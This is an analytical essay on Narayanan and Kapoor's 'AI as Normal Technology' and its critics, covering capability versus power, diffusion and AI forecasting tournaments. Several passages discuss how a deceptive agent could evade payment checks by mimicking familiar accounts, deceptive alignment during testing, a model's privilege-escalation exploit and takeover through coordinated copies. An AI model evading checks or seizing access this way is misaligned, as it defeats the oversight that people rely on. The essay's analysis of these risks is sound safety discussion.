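# "AI as Normal Technology": Narayanan and Kapoor on capability, power and AI risk

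## What does the essay claim, and how does it separate capability from power?

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on how artificial intelligence will affect society and what governments should do about it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on 14 April 2025, when Narayanan was a professor at Princeton University and Kapoor a doctoral student there. They mainly argue that the danger from an AI system depends on how people deploy it and how much power they let it have. They think institutions can limit that power without first solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend.

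The essay appeared two weeks after "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research and within a few years becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Commentators soon compared the two. Narayanan and Kapoor explained later in 2025, in a guide on their newsletter (now also called AI as Normal Technology), that the timing was a coincidence. The institute's symposium on AI and democratic freedoms had determined the publication date. They wanted to set out a worldview, by which they mean a set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence that support one another, rather than rebut the arguments for superintelligence one by one. They describe what they consider the median outcome and don't assign probabilities to it. They plan to publish a book-length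 version in 2027.

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Both changed the economy and daily life enormously as tools that people built, sold, regulated and gradually learned to use. They object that optimists and pessimists alike tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

In their guide to "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Nobody could have predicted the social effects of cars or social media from the technology alone, and the popularity of AI companions has already surprised most observers. They concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but doubted it would convey their disagreement with people who see AI as an exception.

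In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI as normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present AI as a tool and predict that people can keep control of it for the foreseeable future, while its economic effects unfold over decades. They recommend that people continue to treat it as a tool, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

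A survey of how firms use AI can test the essay's description now, but its prediction can't be tested yet. Its prescription could hold up even if the prediction failed. If companies gave AI systems sweeping authority in 2030 and regretted it, the forecast would have been wrong, but the advice against doing so would look better than before. The view as a whole is therefore harder to refute than any one of its parts. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis "almost tautological" for readers who already share it, and a very weak claim. That may be true of the core thesis, but it isn't true of the forecasts they attach to it, which many informed people reject.

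Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast extends to a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but they decline to say what comes after it. They suggest that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have foreseen computers. Readers who expect the decisive events to come after the period the essay covers will find little in it to dispute or to reassure them.

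### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages to explain why they expect slow change. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and for a sufficiently disruptive technology it can require changes to laws, social norms and the structure of firms.

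In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a better language model, which is invention. A software company turns it into a product that drafts contracts, which is innovation. A law firm buys a licence and its lawyers start to use the product, which is adoption. Diffusion includes everything that happens as other firms follow: partners rethink how they train juniors and what they charge, insurers revise their policies, and courts decide who answers for a faulty clause. Invention might take months, but nobody can achieve diffusion by releasing a better model. There is disagreement about how fast people are moving through these stages.

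Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. An email-writing model, for example, may produce the same persuasive message for a marketing department and for a criminal seeking passwords, and it often has no way to distinguish the two. The harm depends on what the sender does with the text, and also on mail filters, browser warnings and the recipient's training. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to those systems. An AI would not remove these limits by improving its own design.

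Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore does not depend on AI progress stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the essay rose, which they found strange. They wrote that a weak release was no evidence for their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no evidence against it.

Deployment can begin well before a model reaches the public, because developers run AI agents on their own computers with access to their own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #169*, an instalment of a weekly newsletter on AI, discussed a report by the evaluation organisation METR on the risks of this internal use. METR concluded that the models it examined in February and March 2026 did not yet have the means, motive and opportunity to cause major trouble, but that this might not hold for much longer. In one case a bug had left some of the agents' activity unmonitored. The thesis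 is consistent with internal deployment if "deployment" covers any use with real access, inside a laboratory or out. But it is then less reassuring than it first seems, because several of the stages that slow a technology's spread through the economy do not apply when a developer runs a model on its own servers.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define their terms most clearly in a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and they regard it as intrinsic to a system. Power is the ability to modify the environment, and it depends on how people design the setting in which the system operates, such as which accounts it can use, how much money it can spend, and whether anyone has to carry out its instructions. Autonomy is narrower and refers to how far a system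 may act without a person reviewing its actions. A thermostat has a good deal of autonomy but little power, while the reverse is true of an adviser whose every recommendation a minister reads and then follows.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difference with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei first lists capabilities, including proving unsolved theorems and writing excellent novels. He then adds that the system can act on the internet, order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these are permissions, which somebody has to grant. They also argue that no AI system, however capable, will do the whole job of a medical researcher so long as society refuses to let AI run large experiments on people.

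An example in the essay makes the distinction between capability and power less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent successor to o3, an OpenAI model that can search the web and run programs. Language models are mediocre chess players at best, but this one would play superhuman chess because it would download a chess engine. Without an internet connection, it would play badly. Capability is therefore intrinsic to a system only once we specify the means it may use. The sensible reading is that capability is what a system can do given a task and the means to carry it out, while power also depends on the access, resources and authority it has.

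### The two arrows

A diagram in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay shows how these terms relate. One arrow leads from rising capability to power, and a second leads from power to loss of control. The first represents the possibility that more capable systems come to hold more and more power. The second represents the possibility that systems with enough power act against human interests in ways that people can no longer stop. Narayanan and Kapoor think capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, and they consider it irrelevant to the argument whether anyone calls the result humanlike or superhuman. This leaves two places to intervene, one at each arrow.

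People who hold what Narayanan and Kapoor call the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable system from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They therefore try to align the system so that it does no harm with the power it gets.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view on both points. They credit alignment training with making chatbots less offensive and easier to sell, but think it is too brittle to be the main defence, partly because a model often lacks the context needed to tell whether a request is harmful. They are hopeful about the first arrow, keeping capable AI from gaining dangerous power. They argue that organisations extend trust in small steps, so a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them "as quickly as possible" would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone let it run a factory. They add that businesses lose money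 on AI they cannot control and that regulators can punish careless deployment. Their argument also relies on the disputed premise that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI.

The two steps are connected, although the diagram makes them look independent. If a firm gives a system more access because of its good record, a misaligned system that behaves well only during tests can gain power at the first step. Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem, known as deceptive alignment, "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They also warn that developers increase a model's power when they try to make it safe by leaving safety decisions to it, or by giving it access to users' private data so that it can judge the users' intentions.

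### An invented example: the payment agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay 10,000 invoices of $500 each, and the agent sends 1% of the payments to the wrong account. If the agent pays directly and nobody can recover the money, the company loses 100 payments, or $50,000. If the company instead holds each payment for a day, and its checks catch 90 of the 100 errors in time to cancel those payments, it loses only $5,000.

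In general, the loss is N × v × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of invoices, v the value of each, e the agent's error rate and c the share of errors that the checks catch. Capability affects only e, which is 1% in both cases. The company has changed c from 0 to 0.9. Without the hold, it would need a model that errs a tenth as often to get the same result. The hold makes suppliers wait a day longer, and somebody must look into the flagged payments. But it keeps most of the benefit of automation, unlike having a clerk approve all 10,000 payments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such total review to turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to cheaper, less safe arrangements.

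The calculation depends on the errors being accidents. The company measured its 90% on mistakes that were unrelated to the check, such as a misread digit or an outdated account number. If the agent is misdirecting payments on purpose, and the checks look for unfamiliar accounts and unusual sums, it can pick familiar-looking accounts and ordinary sums. In the worst case, c falls to zero and the loss returns to $50,000. The loss could be even higher, because the check doesn't prevent the agent from misdirecting more than 100 payments.

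A cap on the money an agent can release is more reliable. If the agent can release no more than $20,000 a day without a person's signature, it cannot lose more than that in a day, whatever its reasons, provided that it cannot change the cap, forge the signature or talk someone into signing.

### Can a system take power that nobody gave it?

That proviso exposes a weakness in how the Knight First Amendment Institute essay introduces power. Narayanan and Kapoor first discuss the power of humanity. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. On this account, AI is one more tool, and the power belongs to whoever uses it. A few lines later, Narayanan and Kapoor write of AI systems with increasing power of their own. An increase in humanity's power does not show who will hold the power they attribute to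 AI systems.

The later definition in AI Snake Oil closes the gap by making power depend on how people design the environment. Taken strictly, this definition assumes the conclusion, because if a system has only the power that people design for it, they can always withhold power "regardless of capability level". But the essay itself defines power as the ability to modify one's environment, and by that definition a system that finds a hole in the permissions software has gained power that nobody meant it to have. One could answer that the hole was a design fault. That is true, but it means the designers' control depends on their finding such holes before the system does.

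In *AI #169*, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's model Mythos had broken the security of Apple's macOS in April 2026 with a privilege-escalation exploit, a technique that turns limited access to a computer into full control of it, and that the flaw was still unfixed in May. An exploit made during security work is very different from an AI system seizing computers for its own ends. But it shows that what Narayanan and Kapoor call capability now includes the means of getting around some of the limits on what they call power.

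*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, generalises the idea. It describes some power as "keyholder" power: a billionaire can move money because banks respond to the right password and signature, and a fantasy king rules because only the true heir can open certain locks. It defines intelligence as the ability to escalate privilege, as a hacker does. According to the post, no individual seems to have done this suddenly since humans began to allocate resources through privileges, and it may get harder as people put more of the world behind locks. But the post also notes that humans once upset the natural order and put chimpanzees in zoos, when no system of keys existed to stop them. If power mostly grows out of existing power, as the post claims, giving an AI system a modest amount could matter more than the amount suggests.

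### Patel on authority and trust

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argued that power is mostly granted. He had once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive, and Stalin perhaps the most intelligent who ever lived. Patel argued that if intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world.

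Patel argues that power comes largely from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president authority. Games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers remove authority and trust and reward only strategic reasoning. Patel accepts that AI can be power-seeking and that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. His narrower claim, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, is that training AI to excel at valuable tasks such as coding does not give it much power.

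This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the first arrow, but Patel's conclusion is less comfortable than theirs. He argues that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. Owners and customers would hand over power voluntarily, without any AI having to steal it.

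I think the best reply to Patel's human examples comes from the same issue, *AI #169*, though Mowshowitz does not mention Patel there.

Mowshowitz argues that the weak link between intelligence and power holds within the human range of ability and for someone who acts through a single human body. Presidents and physicists all fall within that narrow range, so other qualities decide which of them gains power. We could learn little from the same statistics about a mind far outside the range, just as comparing strong and weak chimpanzees would not have helped anyone predict that humans would keep chimpanzees in zoos.

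Readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast post completed the objection by arguing that a human leader needs authority and trust because one person can do so little alone. An AI system can run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow, and if the copies share its aims, it has less need to win anyone over. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, which also carries Patel's piece, imagined thousands of cooperating copies with a physicist's understanding of nature and a politician's understanding of people.

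The reply seriously weakens the argument from presidents and physicists, but it doesn't refute all of Patel's point. Copies of an AI system need chips and electricity, which belong to someone. Until the system can get them by theft or deceit, it depends on somebody's permission, much as a human leader does. That permission may be easy to get, however. Another of Patel's readers pointed out that the institutions making AI smarter are also deploying it in the economy, defence and government, so greater ability tends to bring AI greater reach, unlike in Trevithick's case.

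## Can AI become far more capable than people who use AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor's hope of keeping capable AI from gaining dangerous power depends partly on their premise that AI won't become much more capable than people who use it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that this would make AI far easier to control than people think when they picture a "galaxy brain" in a box, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion are unfounded.

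### People and their tools

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is confused to rank species by intelligence along a single line, with future AI far beyond humans, as popular accounts of superintelligence often do. They argue that intelligence is poorly defined as a comparison between species, that nobody can measure it on a one-dimensional scale, and that the ranking leaves out people's tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard human intelligence as special because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. They infer that an AI system should be compared with people who also have AI. A spreadsheet adds up columns faster than any accountant, but people don't consider spreadsheets more capable than accountants, because accountants use them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with it, and they call the usual conception of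 superintelligence incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far outperform people who use it in some tasks, such as chess. Chess programs are so much better than the best players that a person paired with one can hardly improve on its moves. They attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most work. In the few practical tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

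### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is also misleading because it lacks the "irreducible error" found in many real-world tasks, meaning error that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. Both chess players see the whole board and no dice are involved, so faster calculation keeps helping. Forecasting an election is different because some of what decides the result has not happened when the forecaster has to answer.

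Chance limits how accurate a forecast can be. Suppose a weighted coin lands heads 70% of the time, and forecasters are graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one who always says 80% will average 0.22. In general, the average is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where p is the true chance and q is the forecast. Better judgement can reduce only the second term, which is 0.01 for the forecaster who says 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained people have already removed nearly all of this avoidable error in forecasting, and that something similar holds for persuasion.

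The first term is fixed only for a given amount of information. For someone who could measure the force of each toss, the chance of heads on each toss would be close to 0 or 1, and they could score far better than 0.21.

### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", replied for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He first defends the idea of a scale of intelligence. His favourite reply is a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define across species. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. These hard cases don't change the fact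 that a jumbo jet is larger than a human.

Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein. Anyone who ignored the difference between Mozart and the shrew would make bad predictions about both. If the world had contained only tree shrews and Mozart was due in a few years, it would be natural to describe him as "more intelligent".

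This shows that a vague scale can still rank some things. It is a weaker objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with people who use it, because a tree shrew could not have used Mozart's abilities the way people can use AI's. They could drop the word "incoherent" without weakening their argument much, since they already accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They would still have to show that people who use AI will become more capable as AI does.

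Alexander's other objection is about where the limit lies. He agrees that some fields have irreducible error but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level, or even to think that there is one human level. The best performer in a city usually beats the best in a village, and better methods then beat both. In 1980, someone might have thought that nobody could forecast better than professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", a small group with much better records, and the forecasting website Metaculus found ways to weight many people's predictions so that the combined forecasts were more accurate than those of single individuals. Alexander adds that evolution did not select humans for accurate forecasting.

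Alexander concedes in a footnote that the limit on forecasting ability could be anywhere, including exactly where people are now. One reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that his analogies suggest slowing gains, since runners keep getting faster but by smaller and smaller margins. The reader agreed with Alexander overall but thought Alexander needed to show that AI improves differently from athletes, perhaps because the limit on how many transistors fit in a building is much higher than the limit on muscle.

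### The reply of September 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their guide to AI as Normal Technology on 9 September 2025. They wrote that Alexander had assumed a biological view of human ability, which they explicitly reject. They asked whether he thought they meant that a savannah-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. Alexander treats continuing improvement in human performance as a refutation of their thesis, but they consider it central to that thesis.

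Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the irreducible error in forecasting can change over time. Better polling improves forecasts, as does training in how to use the extra data, and some of that training might come from research done with AI. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they hypothesize that the structure of forecasting does not reward huge amounts of computation as chess does, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can forecast almost as accurately as possible.

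The reply addresses the savannah argument but not the history of forecasting, which Alexander attributed to better methods rather than better brains. In that history, people several times mistook the current best for the limit, but they also adopted each improvement, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Experiments are needed to find out whether machines can make a further improvement that people with simple tools cannot match.

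### What they predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their wording is imprecise. Human forecasters are often poorly calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen more or less often than 80% of the time, and human persuaders run out of patience. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these weaknesses minor but don't specify how much to allow for them. They also give no threshold for "meaningfully".

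### Forecasting: professionals against bots

The closest test is a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, in which AI forecasting bots answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters with strong records. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from the bots' questions, subject to some scheduling constraints. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and chose the ten-bot team based on results on questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

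The two teams then receive a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. If the humans gave that outcome 50% and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score about −20. A score of −0.26 corresponds to 50% for the humans and 49.87% for the bots.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals lead by a statistically significant margin? |
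|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which covers questions from May to August. The professionals' lead could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The literal prediction still holds in this series because the bots have not beaten a professional team by any margin.

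The trend supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view much less. When they published the essay, the professionals were clearly ahead and the bots showed no sign of catching up. A year later, that lead had almost disappeared. Wilson reported that nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring 2026, but only four did so in the summer. The team score changed too little between those two seasons to count as further progress.

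Irreducible error would also lead to parity. If trained people are near the limit, improving machines should catch up with them and then stop improving. If Alexander is right, the bots' score should pass zero and keep climbing. The next few seasons will be a better test of this than the last few, though the tournament is not very sensitive. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval for spring of −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 shared questions. With similar spread, the bots would need to lead by nearly four points for the difference to be statistically significant.

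The questions also cover more topics than the prediction does. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked about geopolitics and elections, but also about sport, space and how many cars Tesla would deliver. The bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions, though small samples make both figures unreliable. If a bot team were better at estimating car deliveries but worse at judging elections, it could match the professionals overall without contradicting the prediction.

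### Forecasting: the Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

Machines have done better in the Metaculus Cup, where members of the public and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions, including some on geopolitics. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI came third. On 20 August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) showed a bot leading the best human by about 40 points in the summer Cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the Cup as an example of AI equalling or beating top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election.

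This comes closer to contradicting the prediction, which covers trained individuals as well as teams. But luck partly determines who wins a single short contest with many entrants, and the Cup does not compare bots with a team whose members can discuss their forecasts.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides weaker evidence of parity. The institute announced the result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecasting firm Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute had compared improving AI models with a fixed human record. This matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to improve too.

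A different finding from ForecastBench supports Narayanan and Kapoor. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it, so a forecaster could have matched the best by copying the price. Prices may already be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, but the result could also mean that nobody has yet built a good enough forecaster.

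Alexander considered whether forecasting has much room to improve in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. In 2010, prediction markets' typical errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models on sport and 6% smaller on films, which may mean the simple models had already captured most of what anyone could know. Alexander leaned about 70–30 towards there being more room.

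Other kinds of questions may also show more room for improvement than ordinary ones do. Experts whom Alexander consulted still rate AI below the best superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the stock market. Alexander also writes that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. For example, a forecast from the summer gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, during 2026. One miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction are a bias, which better judgement can in principle remove. Trained people therefore don't seem to be near the limit of forecasting accuracy, at least on AI progress.

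### Persuasion and self-interest

Alexander also doubts that people are near the limit of persuasion. In the AI Futures Project post, he suggests that someone who had seen only their native village could not have predicted people as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. If an AI system in an experiment raised twice as much for charity as professional canvassers did from similar people, that would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction, because nobody could double the canvassers' results if canvassers were already close to the limit.

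Evidence that AI is persuasive might still not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study of how well language models persuade people. In some of its tests, participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. In others, they gave up nothing and only had to say whether they believed a claim after the conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such tests do not necessarily show that AI can persuade people to do something dangerous. By that standard, donating to a canvasser's cause or changing an opinion does not count as acting against self-interest.

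The standard makes their prediction hard to test. Ethics committees will not let researchers persuade volunteers to ruin themselves, and people might freely accept any harm small enough for an experiment. It is also unclear whether someone must know that the act is harmful. A fraud victim who sends savings to a false investment scheme loses badly but expects to gain. If that counts, the natural test would be to compare AI with human fraudsters. If it doesn't, the prediction covers only people who are persuaded to harm themselves knowingly, which is a small part of what makes superhuman persuasion frightening. It could leave out an employee whom an AI system tricks into handing over a password, who may not see the act as against their own interests.

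### Better AI on the human side

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Alexander created a problem for both predictions. If AI improves "both sides of the human-AI comparison", people could always keep up by using the AI they were competing against. A forecaster who is allowed to consult the best bot can copy its answer and tie. The prediction could then fail only if people made the bot's forecasts worse by changing them.

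Narayanan and Kapoor count chess as a game in which AI has surpassed people, even though a player can tie with a chess program by copying its moves. To be consistent, they must ask of forecasting, too, whether people add anything to what the machine would do alone. They also specified "simple automated tools" for forecasting, which would exclude a state-of-the-art forecasting bot. The Metaculus professionals already had some AI help in 2025, but those Metaculus asked said learning to work as a team had helped them more. A cleaner experiment would have three teams answer the same questions: professionals with simple tools, the best bots, and professionals who can see the bots' forecasts. If the third team did no better than the bots, AI would have surpassed people at forecasting, as it has at chess.

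Even when a bot is only as accurate as human forecasters, it can be much faster and cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars, as Alexander notes, while a bot can answer any question at once. Narayanan and Kapoor treat speed as irrelevant outside a few unusual tasks because they are thinking about how well someone can do one piece of work. But a government that needs 10,000 forecasts by Friday will get them from machines, even if people would have been slightly more accurate. Alexander made the general point in the AI Futures Project post that even if nothing can be much cleverer than the brightest humans, AI systems of that ability could run many times faster than people, in as many copies as anyone wanted.

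## Will people hand power to AI slowly enough for institutions to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect handing power to AI to take decades, because people, firms and laws adapt more slowly than software improves. If they are right, institutions will have time to find and correct mistakes before AI systems hold much authority. However, most of their evidence concerns how much people used AI up to 2025, and people can use a system heavily without letting it decide anything. For example, a government could get 10,000 forecasts from an AI system and still decide for itself whether to act on them.

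### The evidence for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with high-stakes decisions. For an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most of these apply regression or similar decades-old statistical methods to a small set of hand-picked variables. They found none that used transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

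Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the lag in adopting AI mainly to safety. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Such errors are hard to catch in complex models with many variables, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add their own checks.

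People also made little use of AI where the stakes were low. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The study behind these figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. That implies a gain of about 25% during the hours when people used AI, so the total was small because they seldom used it.

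Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI adoption with electrification, drawing on Paul David's study. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines. They also had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers.

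This is good evidence that large economic gains from AI could take decades, but weaker evidence that people will be slow to depend on AI. A factory with electric motors depended on its power supply from the first day, even if the productivity gains came much later.

### Alexander on the boldest adopters

Alexander argued in the AI Futures Project post that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion only has to type a question. Alexander, himself a doctor, cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

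He also doubts that hours of use measure AI's importance. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set each country's tariffs, because popular chatbots suggested much the same formula. The government denied it, but if it did use AI this way, a single chatbot session affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the statistics on work hours.

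Alexander cares most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. In one survey he cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor have no real answer about armed forces because their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, a large omission from an argument about how quickly people will give AI power.

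### Deployment is not diffusion

In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their opponents confuse diffusion with deployment, which means making a capability available to users. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. ChatGPT's "thinking" models reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI added them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. ChatGPT itself reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

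Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about doctors. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but that included using software to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

That 12% is hard to reconcile with Alexander's 76%. The two surveys probably counted different things, since a doctor can consult ChatGPT about a treatment without asking it to check a diagnosis. Neither figure shows how often a doctor changed a patient's treatment because of the answer.

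Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI adoption feels faster than the adoption of earlier technologies, and that they were wrong to dismiss this as a cognitive bias. People who got the internet in the 1990s had years to prepare, trying it at work or at a friend's house while computers became cheaper. Now a new capability reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it, though Narayanan and Kapoor think people usually decide not to.

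### Use and authority

Nearly all of these figures measure use, and none measures authority, meaning what a system may do without human approval. Suppose one employee spends an hour a day rewriting a chatbot's paragraphs, while another takes five minutes to connect an AI agent to the company's email and bank accounts. The first adds far more to the statistics on work hours, but the second has handed over far more power. To measure authority, researchers would have to count the systems that can send messages, spend money or change records without approval, and find out what limits apply to each.

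A consumer agent that drafts an email and waits for its user to press "send" has little authority. It has much more once the user lets it send email and buy things on its own, though the user may then spend less time on it. The user can make this change with one click and without reorganising anything, so the barriers that delayed the gains from electrification would hardly slow it down. Banks and courts would still need time to work out who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, so they would be adapting after users had handed over the authority.

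Figures on programming come closer to measuring authority. Alexander quoted Microsoft's chief executive as saying in 2025 that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code. Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its main codebase, so the agent's work has real effects. But these percentages don't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the code.

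Slow diffusion also offers little protection against people who want to cause harm. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs, citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising wages even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *AI as Normal Technology* that they had never based their argument about misuse on slow diffusion, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

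### Gradual does not mean normal

Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion and still deny that slow diffusion makes AI normal. Slow adoption is evidence about the institutions that adopt a technology, but much weaker evidence about the technology itself or where it will lead. If machines eventually did most mental and physical work, that would be unlike anything electricity did, even if it took 50 years.

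Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on how to treat AI could survive this objection. Their comparison with electricity is more vulnerable to it, because it supports a forecast of how fast the transition will happen but provides little evidence about where it will end. A slow transition also helps only if institutions use the time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

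### Can AI speed up AI research?

The barriers to diffusion are weakest inside AI laboratories, which, as Alexander notes, face little regulation and employ people who are very good at using AI. He expects this to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods used to build AI and each generation speeds up the next. A superintelligent system could then help remove barriers elsewhere, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

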